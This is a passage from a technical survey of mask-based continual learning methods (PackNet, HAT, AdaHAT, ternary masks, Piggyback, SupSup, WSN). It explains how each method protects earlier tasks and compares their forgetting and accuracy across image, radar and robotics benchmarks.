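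Other pruning ratios change which tasks are short of weights. With 50% pruning, the first task keeps half the network and the tenth about 0.1%. With 90% pruning, the tenth keeps 3.9%, but the first keeps only 10%. Equal shares for four tasks would require pruning 75%, then two thirds, then half, then nothing, and this schedule requires knowing in advance that there will be four tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PackNet with equal shares and calls this requirement one of PackNet's main problems, since an agent that keeps learning may face any number of tasks.

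### ImageNet, birds, cars and flowers

The main experiment starts with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights below its output layer, already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Mallya and Lazebnik pruned it by 50% or 75% and retrained it on ImageNet for ten passes. They then added three tasks: telling apart 200 kinds of birds, 196 kinds of cars and 102 kinds of flowers. After each new task, they pruned 75% of the newly trained weights. Every task had its own output layer.

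They compared PackNet with three alternatives. Classifier-only training freezes the whole ImageNet network and trains just a new output layer. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records the old network's outputs on the new task's images and trains the network to keep reproducing them. The third alternative fine-tunes a separate copy of the network for each task. The table gives the share of images for which the top answer was wrong, in per cent:

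| | Separate networks | PackNet, 75% first | PackNet, 50% first | LwF | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.87 | 29.33 | 39.23 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 22.57 | 24.95 | 25.72 | 30.42 | 36.76 |
| Cars | 13.97 | 15.75 | 18.08 | 22.97 | 56.42 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 9.75 | 10.09 | 15.21 | 20.50 |
| Total size | 2,173 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 562 MB | 562 MB |

With 75% initial pruning, PackNet's error is within 2.4 points of that of separate networks on each of the three added tasks, and it uses little more than a quarter of the storage. The classifier-only errors show how much the new tasks depend on training weights below the output layer. Increasing the initial pruning ratio from 50% to 75% raised the ImageNet error by 1.5 points and lowered the car error by 2.3, so the choice of ratio involves a tradeoff between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the added tasks.

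VGG-16 is easy to prune because it has far more weights than it needs. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are more compact, with 27 million and 8.6 million parameters, yet pruning half their weights raised the ImageNet error by only 0.45 and 0.04 points. On flowers, the smallest dataset, both did slightly better than separately trained networks.

Mallya and Lazebnik also added Places365, a scene-recognition task with 1.8 million images, more than ImageNet has. With 75% initial pruning, PackNet's error on Places365 was 46.99% after only ten passes through the data, while a separate network's was 46.35% after 60 to 90. A network trained on both datasets at once had an error of 45.98% on Places365 but 33.49% on ImageNet, where PackNet's error was 30.87%. They conclude that PackNet beats joint training here, but the evidence is thin. They compared it with only one jointly trained network, downloaded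 from the creators of Places365, and a different mix of the two datasets might have balanced the errors better.

### The effect of task order

Tasks added later had higher error. With 50% initial pruning, the error on cars was 16.00% when cars came first after ImageNet, 18.34% when they came second and 19.91% when they came third. Across the three tasks, moving from first to third place raised error by about three points. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute this to the shrinking pool of free weights and advise adding the hardest or least related task first.

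The paper's figures suggest that the number of weights a task keeps is only part of the explanation. When the car task was trained third, it kept about 9.4 million weights. When it was trained first, in the test with 90% pruning, it kept only about 6.7 million but had a lower error, 17.84%. A task trained third also has fewer free weights to train before pruning, and its mask includes all the weights frozen for the two earlier tasks, whether or not they are useful to it.

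Tests by De Lange and colleagues contradict the advice about task order. They divided 200 classes of small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) into ten tasks. On their standard network, PackNet's final accuracy was 50.6% when the tasks went from easy to hard, 49.1% in random order and 43.2% from hard to easy. Hard-to-easy was also the worst order on the three other network sizes they tried. The results may disagree because VGG-16 already had general visual features from ImageNet, while these networks started untrained, so the first task had to supply features for all the others.

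### What the guarantee covers

Once PackNet has frozen a task's weights, the network will give the same output for any input under that task's mask, whatever it learns later. This holds even for unrelated tasks and doesn't depend on accurate importance scores, but it doesn't prevent losses from pruning itself. In Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments, 75% pruning raised VGG-16's ImageNet error from 28.42% to 30.87% before the network was trained on the later bird classification task. If ImageNet performance is first measured after pruning, PackNet's backward transfer is zero, even though the error is 2.45 points higher than in the original network.

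Limiting that loss also requires data from the old task. Pruning by magnitude needs no examples, but the ten passes of retraining used ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. If a pretrained model's training data are unavailable, retraining would need substitute data, as computing Fisher scores does.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the task, since the wrong mask gives the wrong network. Even with the right masks, PackNet can't produce outputs for all tasks in one pass, because a filter's output depends on which of its weights are switched on. Pruning whole filters would make this possible, because the filters of old tasks could run without input from the new ones. When Mallya and Lazebnik tried it, they could remove only about 30% of VGG-16's filters without substantially hurting ImageNet accuracy. Of the 4,000 filters removed, 3,730 came from the last, fully connected layers, which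 left few free weights in the lower layers. Mallya and Lazebnik could add only one task, and the error on cars was 34.78%.

Frozen weights can't improve either. If training on cars produces a feature that would help with ImageNet, the ImageNet mask leaves it out. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an idea of how much improvement this can prevent. They trained networks to recognize 54 radar waveforms, divided into ten tasks. Joint training on all the data so far had a backward transfer of +9.2 points with a single pass over each task and +1.8 with five, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for PackNet. Some of joint training's gain comes from seeing the old examples again, which PackNet doesn't do.

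### Results on longer sequences

In the main comparison by De Lange and colleagues, PackNet had the highest accuracy of the continual learning methods on the ten Tiny ImageNet tasks in random order, at 49.1%. Memory aware synapses reached 46.9%, EWC 42.4% and plain fine-tuning 21.3%, while joint training reached 55.7%. PackNet typically started with lower accuracy than the other methods on each new task, because it could use only part of the network, but it finished ahead of them because its accuracy on each task did not fall afterwards.

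The order was different on the radar tasks. The score there is F1, which combines how many waveforms of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. All methods received the task label:

| | F1, one pass | F1, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 25.3 | −60.9 |
| EWC | 51.3 | 59.3 | −1.2 |
| PackNet | 51.4 | 58.9 | 0.2 |
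| GEM | 62.8 | 68.7 | −12.8 |
| Joint training | 68.1 | 73.0 | 1.8 |

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores old examples and corrects any training step that would raise the loss on them. It forgot far more than PackNet but still finished about ten points ahead, because it had learned each task better in the first place. It needed a memory of 5,120 examples, which may not be allowed where old data are private. GEM finished four points behind PackNet on Tiny ImageNet, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

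PackNet did especially well in robotics. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, and then on the same ten again. PackNet ended with an average success rate of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for EWC and 0.05 for fine-tuning. On forward transfer, which measures how much faster an agent learns a task than it would from scratch, PackNet scored 0.19, about the same as fine-tuning's 0.20. EWC scored −0.17, which means that protecting old tasks slowed its learning of new ones.

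PackNet cannot detect that it has already been trained on a task. When the ten tasks were repeated, it assigned new weights in the second round and its performance dropped. An agent that had kept all ten skills would have needed no new weights. *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning* (2020) found similar waste when it compared PackNet with a network trained on all tasks together. On simple digit tasks, PackNet needed up to 3.32 times as many weights for the same performance, and the gap grew with heavier pruning.

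Wołczyk and colleagues also tested sequences of three tasks in which the first helps with the third but the second does not. The second task reduced the benefit, even for PackNet, which still had the first task's weights intact. They suggest that having to compute with the second task's weights may be enough to cause this. PackNet always uses all the weights it has frozen, because its masks are a by-product of pruning and can only grow from one task to the next. Mallya and Lazebnik proposed learning the masks together with the weights, which would let a new task leave out old weights that interfere with it.

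## Hard attention to the task: learning which units to protect

PackNet picks each task's weights by a fixed rule, in proportions set beforehand. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) introduced HAT, which instead learns a mask for each task by gradient descent, at the same time as the weights. The mask applies to units, meaning single neurons or, in a convolutional layer, whole filters. A new task's mask can leave out units used by earlier tasks.

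Serrà and colleagues motivate HAT with two tasks that use the same pictures of brown or black birds and dogs. The network first learns to name the animal, then its colour. Because the inputs are identical, only the task identity can determine which features the network needs. HAT therefore uses the task identity in every layer during training and testing.

### A learned gate for each unit

For every task, HAT gives each unit a trainable number e, called the task embedding, and turns it into a gate:

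a = σ(s · e).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s is a positive scale. The network multiplies the unit's output by a, so the gates form a forward mask. The output layer has no learned gates, because each task has its own outputs.

The scale decides how hard the mask is. A unit with e = 0.5 has a gate of 0.62 at s = 1 and of practically 1 at s = 400. With e = −0.5, the gate is 0.38 at s = 1 and practically 0 at s = 400. A true on/off switch would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent could not train it. HAT therefore starts each epoch, or pass through the training data, with soft gates and hardens them batch by batch:

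s = 1/s_max + (s_max − 1/s_max) · (b − 1)/(B − 1),

where b is the number of the current batch and B the number of batches in the epoch. With s_max = 400 and 101 batches, s is 0.0025 in the first batch, which puts every gate near 0.5. It is about 4 in the second batch, 200 halfway through and 400 at the end. At test time s stays at s_max.

At first this schedule nearly stopped the embeddings from learning. The gradient for e contains the factor s · a · (1 − a), which shrinks toward 0 as the gate approaches 0 or 1. For e = 0.5, the factor is 0.235 at s = 1 but only 0.0009 at s = 20. HAT divides the gradient by this factor and multiplies it by s_max · σ(e) · (1 − σ(e)). For e = 0.5 and s_max = 400, the replacement factor is 94, whatever the current value of s. Serrà and colleagues also keep e between −6 and 6. Raising the learning rate of the embeddings by a factor of 10 to 50 had worked almost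 as well but added another setting to tune.

### Which weights may change

After each task, HAT updates a cumulative mask. For each unit, it keeps the larger of the new gate value and the value stored from earlier tasks. During the next task, this mask scales the gradient g of every weight:

g′ = [1 − min(a_out, a_in)] · g,

where a_in and a_out are the cumulative values of the units at the weight's two ends. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 and 80% of the gradient remains. If both are 1, nothing remains and the weight is frozen. If one is 1 and the other 0, the weight receives its full gradient, even when it leads from the unused unit into the protected one.

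In that last case, changing the weight doesn't affect the old task, even though the task relies on the protected unit. Suppose this unit computes 2·h₁ + 5·h₂, and task A uses the unit that produces h₁ but not the one that produces h₂. Task A's forward mask sets h₂ to zero, so when h₁ is 3, the result on task A is 2·3 + 5·0 = 6. If training on task B changes the 5 to −1, the result on task A is still 2·3 − 1·0 = 6. Changing a weight from a protected unit into an unused one is also harmless, because task A's mask sets the unused unit's output to zero.

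The argument holds only if the gate is exactly zero. If task A's gate for the second unit is 0.2, a fifth of that unit's output still reaches the protected unit, and the gradient rule lets 80% of each change through. Intermediate values therefore allow some forgetting. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, can also cause forgetting. *Redesigned Hard-Attention-to-the-Task for Continual Learning* (Duan, 2023), the notes to a software library for HAT, warns against weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step and can alter those that the mask is meant to freeze. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, can also move frozen weights if it carries over from one task to the next. Resetting the optimizer between tasks prevents this.

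### Two settings for the trade-off

Without some pressure to be economical, the first task could claim every unit. HAT adds c · R to the loss, where

R = Σ a · (1 − A) / Σ (1 − A).

The sums run over all gated units, where a is the current task's gate and A is the cumulative gate value from earlier tasks. If four of ten units are protected and a new task switches on three of them plus two free units, R is 2/6. Reusing protected units adds nothing to R, while each free unit adds more as fewer remain, from 1/6 when six are left to 1/2 when two are left.

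c controls how compact each task's share of the network is. A low c lets one task use most of the capacity, while a high c can force a task into too few units to reach full accuracy. s_max controls stability. If s_max is 25, a unit with e = 0.1 ends up with a gate of 0.92, so a weight between two such units still receives 8% of its gradient in later tasks. If s_max is 400, the weight receives practically none. Serrà and colleagues found that HAT worked reasonably well with s_max from 25 to 800 and c from 0.1 to 2.5, though they checked this on a single task order. They used s_max = 400 and c = 0.75 for most experiments. They also tried letting s rise to infinity, which gives binary masks and no forgetting, but the overall results were worse. The published method therefore lacks PackNet's strict guarantee against forgetting, but it is easier to train.

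Tasks trained with the same c can take different amounts of the network, whereas PackNet's pruning ratio fixes each task's share. When Serrà and colleagues trained HAT on single tasks with c = 1.5, handwritten digits (MNIST) took 1.2% of the weights and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) took 21.4%. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.4% on the digits and from 52.7% to 49.1% on the photographs. Some later work returns to fixed shares. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks filters by an importance score borrowed from game theory and gives each task the top-ranked share, for example 1/T of the filters for T tasks. A 1/T share, like PackNet's equal shares, requires knowing T in advance.

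### Eight image datasets in random order

The main test used eight image classification datasets as eight tasks. Their subjects included digits, house numbers, traffic signs, faces, clothes and everyday objects. Most datasets had between 10 and 100 classes, and their training sets ranged from about 17,000 to 73,000 images. Serrà and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and gave every method 7.1 million parameters. They repeated the experiment ten times with the tasks in different random orders.

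Accuracies on such different tasks are hard to average, so they defined a forgetting ratio for each task:

ρ = (A − A_R) / (A_J − A_R) − 1.

A is the model's accuracy on the task, A_R is that of random guessing, and A_J is that of a network trained jointly on all the tasks so far. A model with 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 10% and joint training 90%, has ρ = 70/80 − 1 = −0.125. A score of 0 matches joint training and −1 matches guessing. The table gives averages over all tasks learned so far, with standard deviations across the ten runs in brackets:

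| | After two tasks | After eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.01) |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 (0.10) | −0.11 (0.01) |
| PathNet | −0.09 (0.16) | −0.17 (0.23) |
| EWC | −0.08 (0.06) | −0.25 (0.03) |
| Frozen after the first task, except the output layer | −0.20 (0.15) | −0.44 (0.06) |
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.20 (0.08) | −0.66 (0.03) |
| Learning without Forgetting | −0.14 (0.13) | −0.80 (0.06) |

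The forgetting ratio reflects how well a network learned each task in the first place as well as how much it later forgot. Progressive networks and PathNet never forget, so their scores of −0.11 and −0.17 come entirely from learning the tasks less well. HAT scores higher than both after eight tasks because it learns the tasks better. The other two methods divide a fixed number of parameters among the tasks beforehand, which leaves few for each one.

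The paper's headline claim is that HAT cuts current rates of forgetting by 45 to 80%. The 45% is the drop in the forgetting ratio after eight tasks, from 0.11 for progressive networks, which forget nothing, to 0.06 for HAT. After two tasks the drop is 75%, from 0.08 for EWC to 0.02 for HAT, but the standard deviations are about as large as the difference. The 80% is a drop in average error, not in the forgetting ratio, which never fell that much. It comes from another experiment, on MNIST digits split into two tasks, where HAT's average error was 1.0%, against 5.1% for the best published result.

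The masks also directly show how much of the network's capacity is in use. Serrà and colleagues plotted the share of weights in use as tasks arrived, both for the whole network and for each layer, and the share of each task's weights that later tasks reused. These plots follow one of the ten task orders, so they show how to monitor capacity better than they show how quickly HAT typically uses it.

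### Unit masks and weight masks

A unit mask is far smaller than a weight mask. Masana, Tuytelaars and van de Weijer (2021), in *Ternary Feature Masks*, count 9,344 units and 54.5 million weights in the image classifier AlexNet, excluding its output layers. For VGG-16, the network in PackNet's main experiment, they count 10,880 units and 119.6 million weights.

The drawback of a unit mask is coarser control. HAT freezes every weight between two protected units, including weights that contribute nothing. The 21.4% of weights that CIFAR-100 needed would correspond to about 46% of the units in each layer if they were spread evenly (0.46 · 0.46 ≈ 0.21). Two such tasks with no units in common would occupy 92% of the units, and HAT would freeze about 85% of the weights, twice as many as the two tasks use. The excess weights lie between a unit that only the first task uses and a unit that only the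 second uses. Neither task depends on these weights, but HAT freezes them because the units at both ends have a cumulative value of 1. In practice tasks share units, which reduces the waste.

*Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared HAT with three methods that learn weight masks, and all three had higher average accuracy over five image benchmarks. HAT averaged 73.9%, Piggyback, which masks a fixed network, 76.2%, SupSup 79.1% and WSN 79.8%, while separate networks averaged 80.1%. HAT still beat Piggyback on two of the five benchmarks. The gap isn't purely an effect of masking units instead of weights, because Piggyback and SupSup also differ from HAT in leaving the underlying weights untrained.

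Being able to reuse old units doesn't guarantee that they help, either. Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained HAT on two sequences that mixed similar and dissimilar tasks. HAT showed no forgetting, but its average accuracy was 63.8%, against 71.0% for separate networks, so sharing a network lowered accuracy overall.

### When the units run out

Once every unit is protected, the network can still learn gates and an output layer for a new task, but it can't change any weight between the gated layers. *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested HAT on 50 scrambled-digit tasks, using a network with three hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units. HAT had nearly exhausted its free units around the eighth task, and its average accuracy dropped steeply from then on.

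Wang, Bo and colleagues set up the experiment to fill the network, so that they could study what happens at the capacity limit. They used a large s_max of 400 and a c of 0.1, which is the bottom of the range that Serrà and colleagues recommend and lets each task use many units. A larger c would probably have postponed the drop but somewhat reduced accuracy on the early tasks.

### Ternary masks and a growing network

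Masana and colleagues deal with the limit by starting with a small network and adding units for each task. For each task, a unit is in one of three states, which take two bits to store. Units added for the task are trained, older units are used without changing the weights among them, and units added later are ignored. Weights from new units into old ones are also trainable. As in HAT, they don't affect old tasks because the new units are switched off for those tasks. The masks are strictly hard, so the old tasks' outputs never change.

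Frozen units may be almost right for a new task. So that the network doesn't have to learn near-copies of them, each task also gets two numbers per unit, γ and β, which turn an old output x into γx + β. This raised average accuracy modestly, from 42.0% to 43.3% on four flower-recognition tasks and by 0.3 points or less on similar tasks with birds and human actions.

Masana and colleagues decide how far to grow the network by trying several sizes on validation data and taking the smallest whose accuracy is close to the best. This search required too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which they divided into ten tasks. They instead gave the first task 55% of the weights and each later task 5%, which uses all the weights after ten tasks. Average accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 59.1% for PackNet and 54.0% for a network frozen after the first task except for its output layers.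 PackNet was ahead on the first three tasks and behind on the other seven, as its free weights ran low. The schedule depends on knowing that there will be ten tasks, so this result doesn't show how the method would perform on an open-ended sequence.

HAT did poorly in some of the same tests. On the bird tasks, its final average accuracy was 24.4%, against 42.1% for PackNet, 46.2% for ternary masks and 36.6% for the frozen network. A shortage of units can't fully explain this, because HAT's accuracy was only 20.5% just after the first task, when nothing was protected yet, while the network without masks reached 37.6%. The difficulty seems to have been learning gates and weights together from a few thousand images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, HAT reached 54.2% over ten randomly chosen tasks, close to 56.0% for ternary masks and 56.4% for PackNet.

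Masana and colleagues point out that without the task label, the system has to run every input under each task's mask and compare the results. Even so, *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) uses HAT for class-incremental learning, combining it with out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an input belongs to a given task.

### Letting protected units move

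If the network can't grow, the remaining option is to give up some protection. For settings with limited capacity, Serrà and colleagues suggested multiplying the old cumulative values by a constant slightly below 1 after each task, but they reported no results. With a constant of 0.9, a unit last used ten tasks ago would have a value of 0.35, and a weight between two such units would receive 65% of its gradient. This decay protects units according to how recently a task used them, regardless of how many tasks depend on them.

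AdaHAT counts the tasks instead. It adds up the masks of all earlier tasks, so each unit's total n says how many of them use it. The gradient of a weight is then multiplied by

r / (min(n_out, n_in) + r), with r = α / (R + ε),

where R is HAT's sparsity term, α is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 0.1. A weight with an unused unit at either end has a minimum of 0 and receives its full gradient. While free units are plentiful and a new task claims half of them, R is 0.5 and r is about 1.7 · 10⁻⁶. A weight between units that one earlier task uses then receives about 1.7 millionths of its gradient, and a weight between units that five tasks use receives a fifth of that. When the new task finds no free units, R falls to 0 and both rates rise sixfold. Protection therefore loosens once capacity is short, and it loosens most where the fewest old tasks depend on the weights.

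The results on 20 scrambled-digit tasks show what this exchange is worth. FWT here is the accuracy just after learning a task minus that of a separate network trained on the same task:

| | Average accuracy (%) | BWT (points) | FWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.6 | −68.1 | 0.1 |
| EWC | 52.3 | −42.0 | −8.9 |
| HAT | 67.6 | −0.1 | −30.5 |
| AdaHAT | 79.9 | −14.7 | −2.5 |

HAT kept almost everything it learned but learned new tasks badly. AdaHAT lost 14.7 points on old tasks and gained 28 on new ones. Loosening the masks alone did not have this effect. Average accuracy was 66.4% with random rates for the protected weights, 68.1% with a constant rate of 10⁻⁶, and 48.8% with no blocking. On the 50-task sequence, removing either the task counts or the dependence on R made AdaHAT worse, though both reduced versions still beat HAT in the long run.

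Surprisingly, rates of a few millionths make a difference, probably because these experiments used the Adam optimizer. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, such rates would barely move the protected weights, and old tasks could hardly have lost 14.7 points. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so shrinking all of a weight's gradients by the same factor has little effect until they become smaller than a tiny constant in the divisor. The actual step can therefore be much larger than expected from the rate. If this explanation is right, the best α also depends on the optimizer. Even with Adam, the results were sensitive to α. A value of 10⁻⁵ caused much more forgetting, while 10⁻⁷ worked well at first but fell behind after about 15 tasks.

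The results on CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks, are harder to interpret. AdaHAT improved the forgetting ratio from −0.75 to −0.62, but HAT had a BWT of −45.6 points, not far from fine-tuning's −54.0. A method that freezes its old weights shouldn't forget that much, and Wang, Wu and colleagues measured no forgetting for HAT on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Something outside the masks was probably changing, perhaps the batch normalization values or weights moved by leftover momentum, so the comparison is weak evidence about a shortage of units.

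Capacity also lasts longer if each task uses less of it. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) use learned gates and penalize the number left open. After each task, they freeze the units whose gates exceed 0.5 and reset the rest for the next task. Because their network runs everything it has learned at once, without a forward mask, a weight from a new unit into a frozen one would disturb the old task. They therefore fix all such weights at zero, whereas HAT can leave them trainable.

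Hashemi and colleagues trained a network of 160 units to reproduce four physical and mathematical systems in turn, three of them chaotic. Over ten runs, their method used a median of 63 units. An earlier method that prunes units by their average activity used 123.5 and ran out of free units in three of the runs. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test HAT. They note that recycling only delays the point at which the network runs out of free units, because a unit never becomes free again once it is assigned to a task.

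## SupSup: a separate mask for each task over a fixed random network

PackNet and HAT run out of capacity because every task trains some of the shared weights and then freezes them. A method that never trains the shared weights avoids this. For each task, it learns only a mask that selects which of the fixed weights to use.

### Piggyback: masks over a pretrained network

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik took this approach in *Piggyback* (2018), with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet as the fixed network. They give each weight a real-valued score for the new task. The network uses a weight if its score is at least 0.005 and treats it as zero otherwise. All scores start at 0.01, so training begins with the complete pretrained network.

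Since a threshold gives no usable gradient, Piggyback uses the straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. For a weight w that carries input x to output y, the gradient for its mask entry is (∂L/∂y) · w · x, and Piggyback applies this gradient to the score. Suppose w = 0.5, x = 1 and ∂L/∂y = 2. The gradient is 1, and a step of size 0.006 lowers the score from 0.010 to 0.004. This is below the threshold, so the weight switches off and y falls by 0.5. After training, Piggyback discards the scores and keeps the mask. Each task's mask takes one bit per weight, or about 3% of the size of a network with 32-bit weights.

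With VGG-16, Piggyback had lower error than separately fine-tuned networks on birds, cars, flowers and sketches. On a fifth task, naming the artist of a painting, its error was 0.07 points higher. Storing the model for ImageNet and the five added tasks took 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. Piggyback's masks don't depend on each other, so the order of the tasks doesn't affect the results. With PackNet, by contrast, errors rose by 4 to 7 points when a task moved from first to last.

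The pretrained weights matter a great deal. Mallya and colleagues also trained masks over a ResNet-50 with random weights. The table shows the resulting errors, in per cent:

| | Separate networks | Masks over ImageNet weights | Masks over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 17.17 | 18.41 | 66.24 |
| Cars | 8.17 | 10.38 | 77.79 |
| Flowers | 3.44 | 5.23 | 71.17 |
| Paintings | 24.40 | 28.67 | 64.74 |
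| Sketches | 19.22 | 20.09 | 43.75 |

Most of these datasets are small, so a large network trained on them from scratch would also do badly. But masks over random weights had an error of 71.48% on ImageNet, which has over a million images, compared with 23.84% for the trained network. Paintings differ most from the ImageNet photographs, and a gap of more than four points remained on them even with pretrained weights. Training separate batch normalization values for the paintings cut the error to 25.92%.

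### Supermasks in a random network

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupSup, a method built on random weights. Earlier work had found that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well on a task without any training of the weights. A mask that picks out such a subnetwork is called a supermask. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, each selecting a different subnetwork.

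SupSup sets each weight to +c or −c at random, with one value of c per layer, and never changes it. For its image benchmarks, it learns a score for each weight with the straight-through estimator, as Piggyback does, but its mask selects the highest-scoring weights in each layer up to a fixed percentage, called the mask's density. SupSup can regenerate the weights from a random seed, so it stores only the seed, the masks, and each task's batch normalization averages.

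Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each and supplied the task label. SupSup reached an average accuracy of 89.58% with 195 MB of storage, while separate networks reached 92.55% with 10,223 MB. Using random weights therefore lowered accuracy by about three points on these tasks and cut storage by a factor of more than fifty. The loss in accuracy is larger on harder tasks. In *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning*, Yadav and Bansal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as a single task. The trained network reached 63.9%, and supermasks fell short of it by at least 8.3% at every density tested.

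### Finding the task by entropy

If nobody supplies the task label, SupSup has to choose a mask for each input. It relies on the assumption that the right mask gives a confident answer. The measure of confidence is the entropy of the output probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Comparing the entropy under each mask in turn would take 2,500 forward passes for 2,500 tasks. SupSup instead superimposes all k masks in one network,

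p(α) = f(x, W ⊙ Σ αᵢMᵢ), with every αᵢ = 1/k at the start,

and computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to the α values. The chosen task is the one whose αᵢ would reduce the entropy fastest if it increased, that is, the one with the largest −∂H/∂αᵢ. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tasks there are.

In an invented example with three masks, a network has four weights, 1, −1, 1 and −1. It computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs "yes" with probability σ(z). For the input (2, 1, 1, 2), the weighted inputs are 2, −1, 1 and −2.

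| Mask | Weights it keeps | z with this mask alone | −∂H/∂αᵢ in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | First and third | 3 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Third and fourth | −1 | −0.20 |

With every α at 1/3, z is (1 + 3 − 1)/3 = 1, the probability p of "yes" is 0.73 and the entropy H is 0.58. The last column shows −∂H/∂αᵢ, which for this network equals z · p(1 − p) · zᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of z under mask i alone. Mask 2 has the largest value in that column, so SupSup chooses it. Used alone, mask 2 gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.19.

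A single gradient describes only the area near the mixture, where masks can interfere with each other. A slower variant therefore drops the half of the masks with the lowest values, computes a new gradient for the rest, and repeats until one mask is left. With 2,500 masks, this takes about 12 rounds.

SupSup can also use this gradient to detect new tasks during training. It turns the values −∂H/∂αᵢ into shares that sum to one. If the largest share is barely above 1/k, no existing mask stands out, and SupSup starts a new one. In the experiments, the threshold was 1.125/k, or 0.375 for three masks. Mask 2's share in the example is 0.47, so SupSup would keep using that mask.

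### 2,500 tasks of scrambled digits

Wortsman and colleagues' longest test of SupSup had 2,500 tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. The network had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. SupSup had task labels in training but not at test time, when it chose the mask from a single image. Its accuracy after all 2,500 tasks was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks. Without task labels in training either, its accuracy was 93.45% after 2,000 tasks and 92.54% after 2,500, when it reached its limit of 2,500 masks. With a larger network, accuracy was 94.91% after 250 tasks. The published accuracies of EWC and synaptic intelligence without labels at test time were 33.88% and 29.31% after ten tasks.

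These results depend on the number of outputs. The digits have ten classes, but Wortsman and colleagues gave the networks up to 500 outputs. The extra outputs are never correct, so training lowers their values, and only the right mask reliably keeps them low for a given input. In the larger network, accuracy after 250 tasks was 57.03% with 25 outputs and 95.66% with 200. Replacing entropy with a measure that uses only the extra outputs raised the 25-output result to 88.19%. The smaller network was much less sensitive to the number of outputs.

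Scrambled digits are also an unusually easy case. The appendix to *Supermasks in Superposition* explains why one gradient can be enough by assuming that each mask is statistically independent of the other tasks' data, which is nearly true for unrelated scramblings. In a harder test, each of 36 tasks rotated the digits by a further ten degrees. SupSup reached 96.13% accuracy, against an upper bound of 98.01%, but it used the slower variant and 128 images from the same task to choose each mask.

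### Confident answers from the wrong mask

In the example with three masks, suppose the input actually belongs to task 1. Mask 1 gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.73, while mask 2, which was not trained on such inputs, gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The calculation is unchanged, so SupSup wrongly chooses mask 2. Wortsman and colleagues report that this happens on more varied and difficult problems, where networks are overconfident about inputs from the wrong task.

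Yadav and Bansal tested SupSup without task labels on Tiny ImageNet, divided into ten tasks of 20 classes. Its accuracy was 10.27%, compared with 7.92% for plain fine-tuning. With labels, SupSup had reached 50.6% on five tasks of 40 classes. Tasks with fewer classes are easier, so with the correct mask for each of the ten tasks, SupSup would probably have classified at least half the images correctly. If so, selecting masks by entropy found the correct one for at most about a fifth of the images, compared with a tenth for random guessing.

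Later methods look for better evidence of the task:

- *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) trains SupSup's masks with a loss for out-of-distribution detection, and *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) uses the same combination.
- *The Solution for the sequential task continual learning track* (2024), a competition entry, stores the mean and variance of the first layer's output for each task. At test time it applies each mask to that layer alone and chooses the task whose stored values match best.
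- *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) still uses entropy, but it runs the image through each task's version of the encoder and compares the results.
- *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) adds small classifiers inside a transformer and picks the task whose classes receive the most confident prediction.

No method can infer a task label from an input that contains no information about it. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on forgetting for models with a single shared output layer. The bound is near zero when the task can be identified from the input, and it rises as tasks become harder to tell apart.

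### Winning SubNetworks and ExSSNeT: training the selected weights

When the task label is available, SupSup's main weakness is its random weights. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks* (Kang, Mina and colleagues, 2022) introduced WSN, which learns scores and weights together. At each step, a forward mask selects the weights with the top c% of scores in each layer, and a gradient mask prevents updates to weights used by earlier tasks. Unlike PackNet, WSN lets a new task leave out frozen weights.

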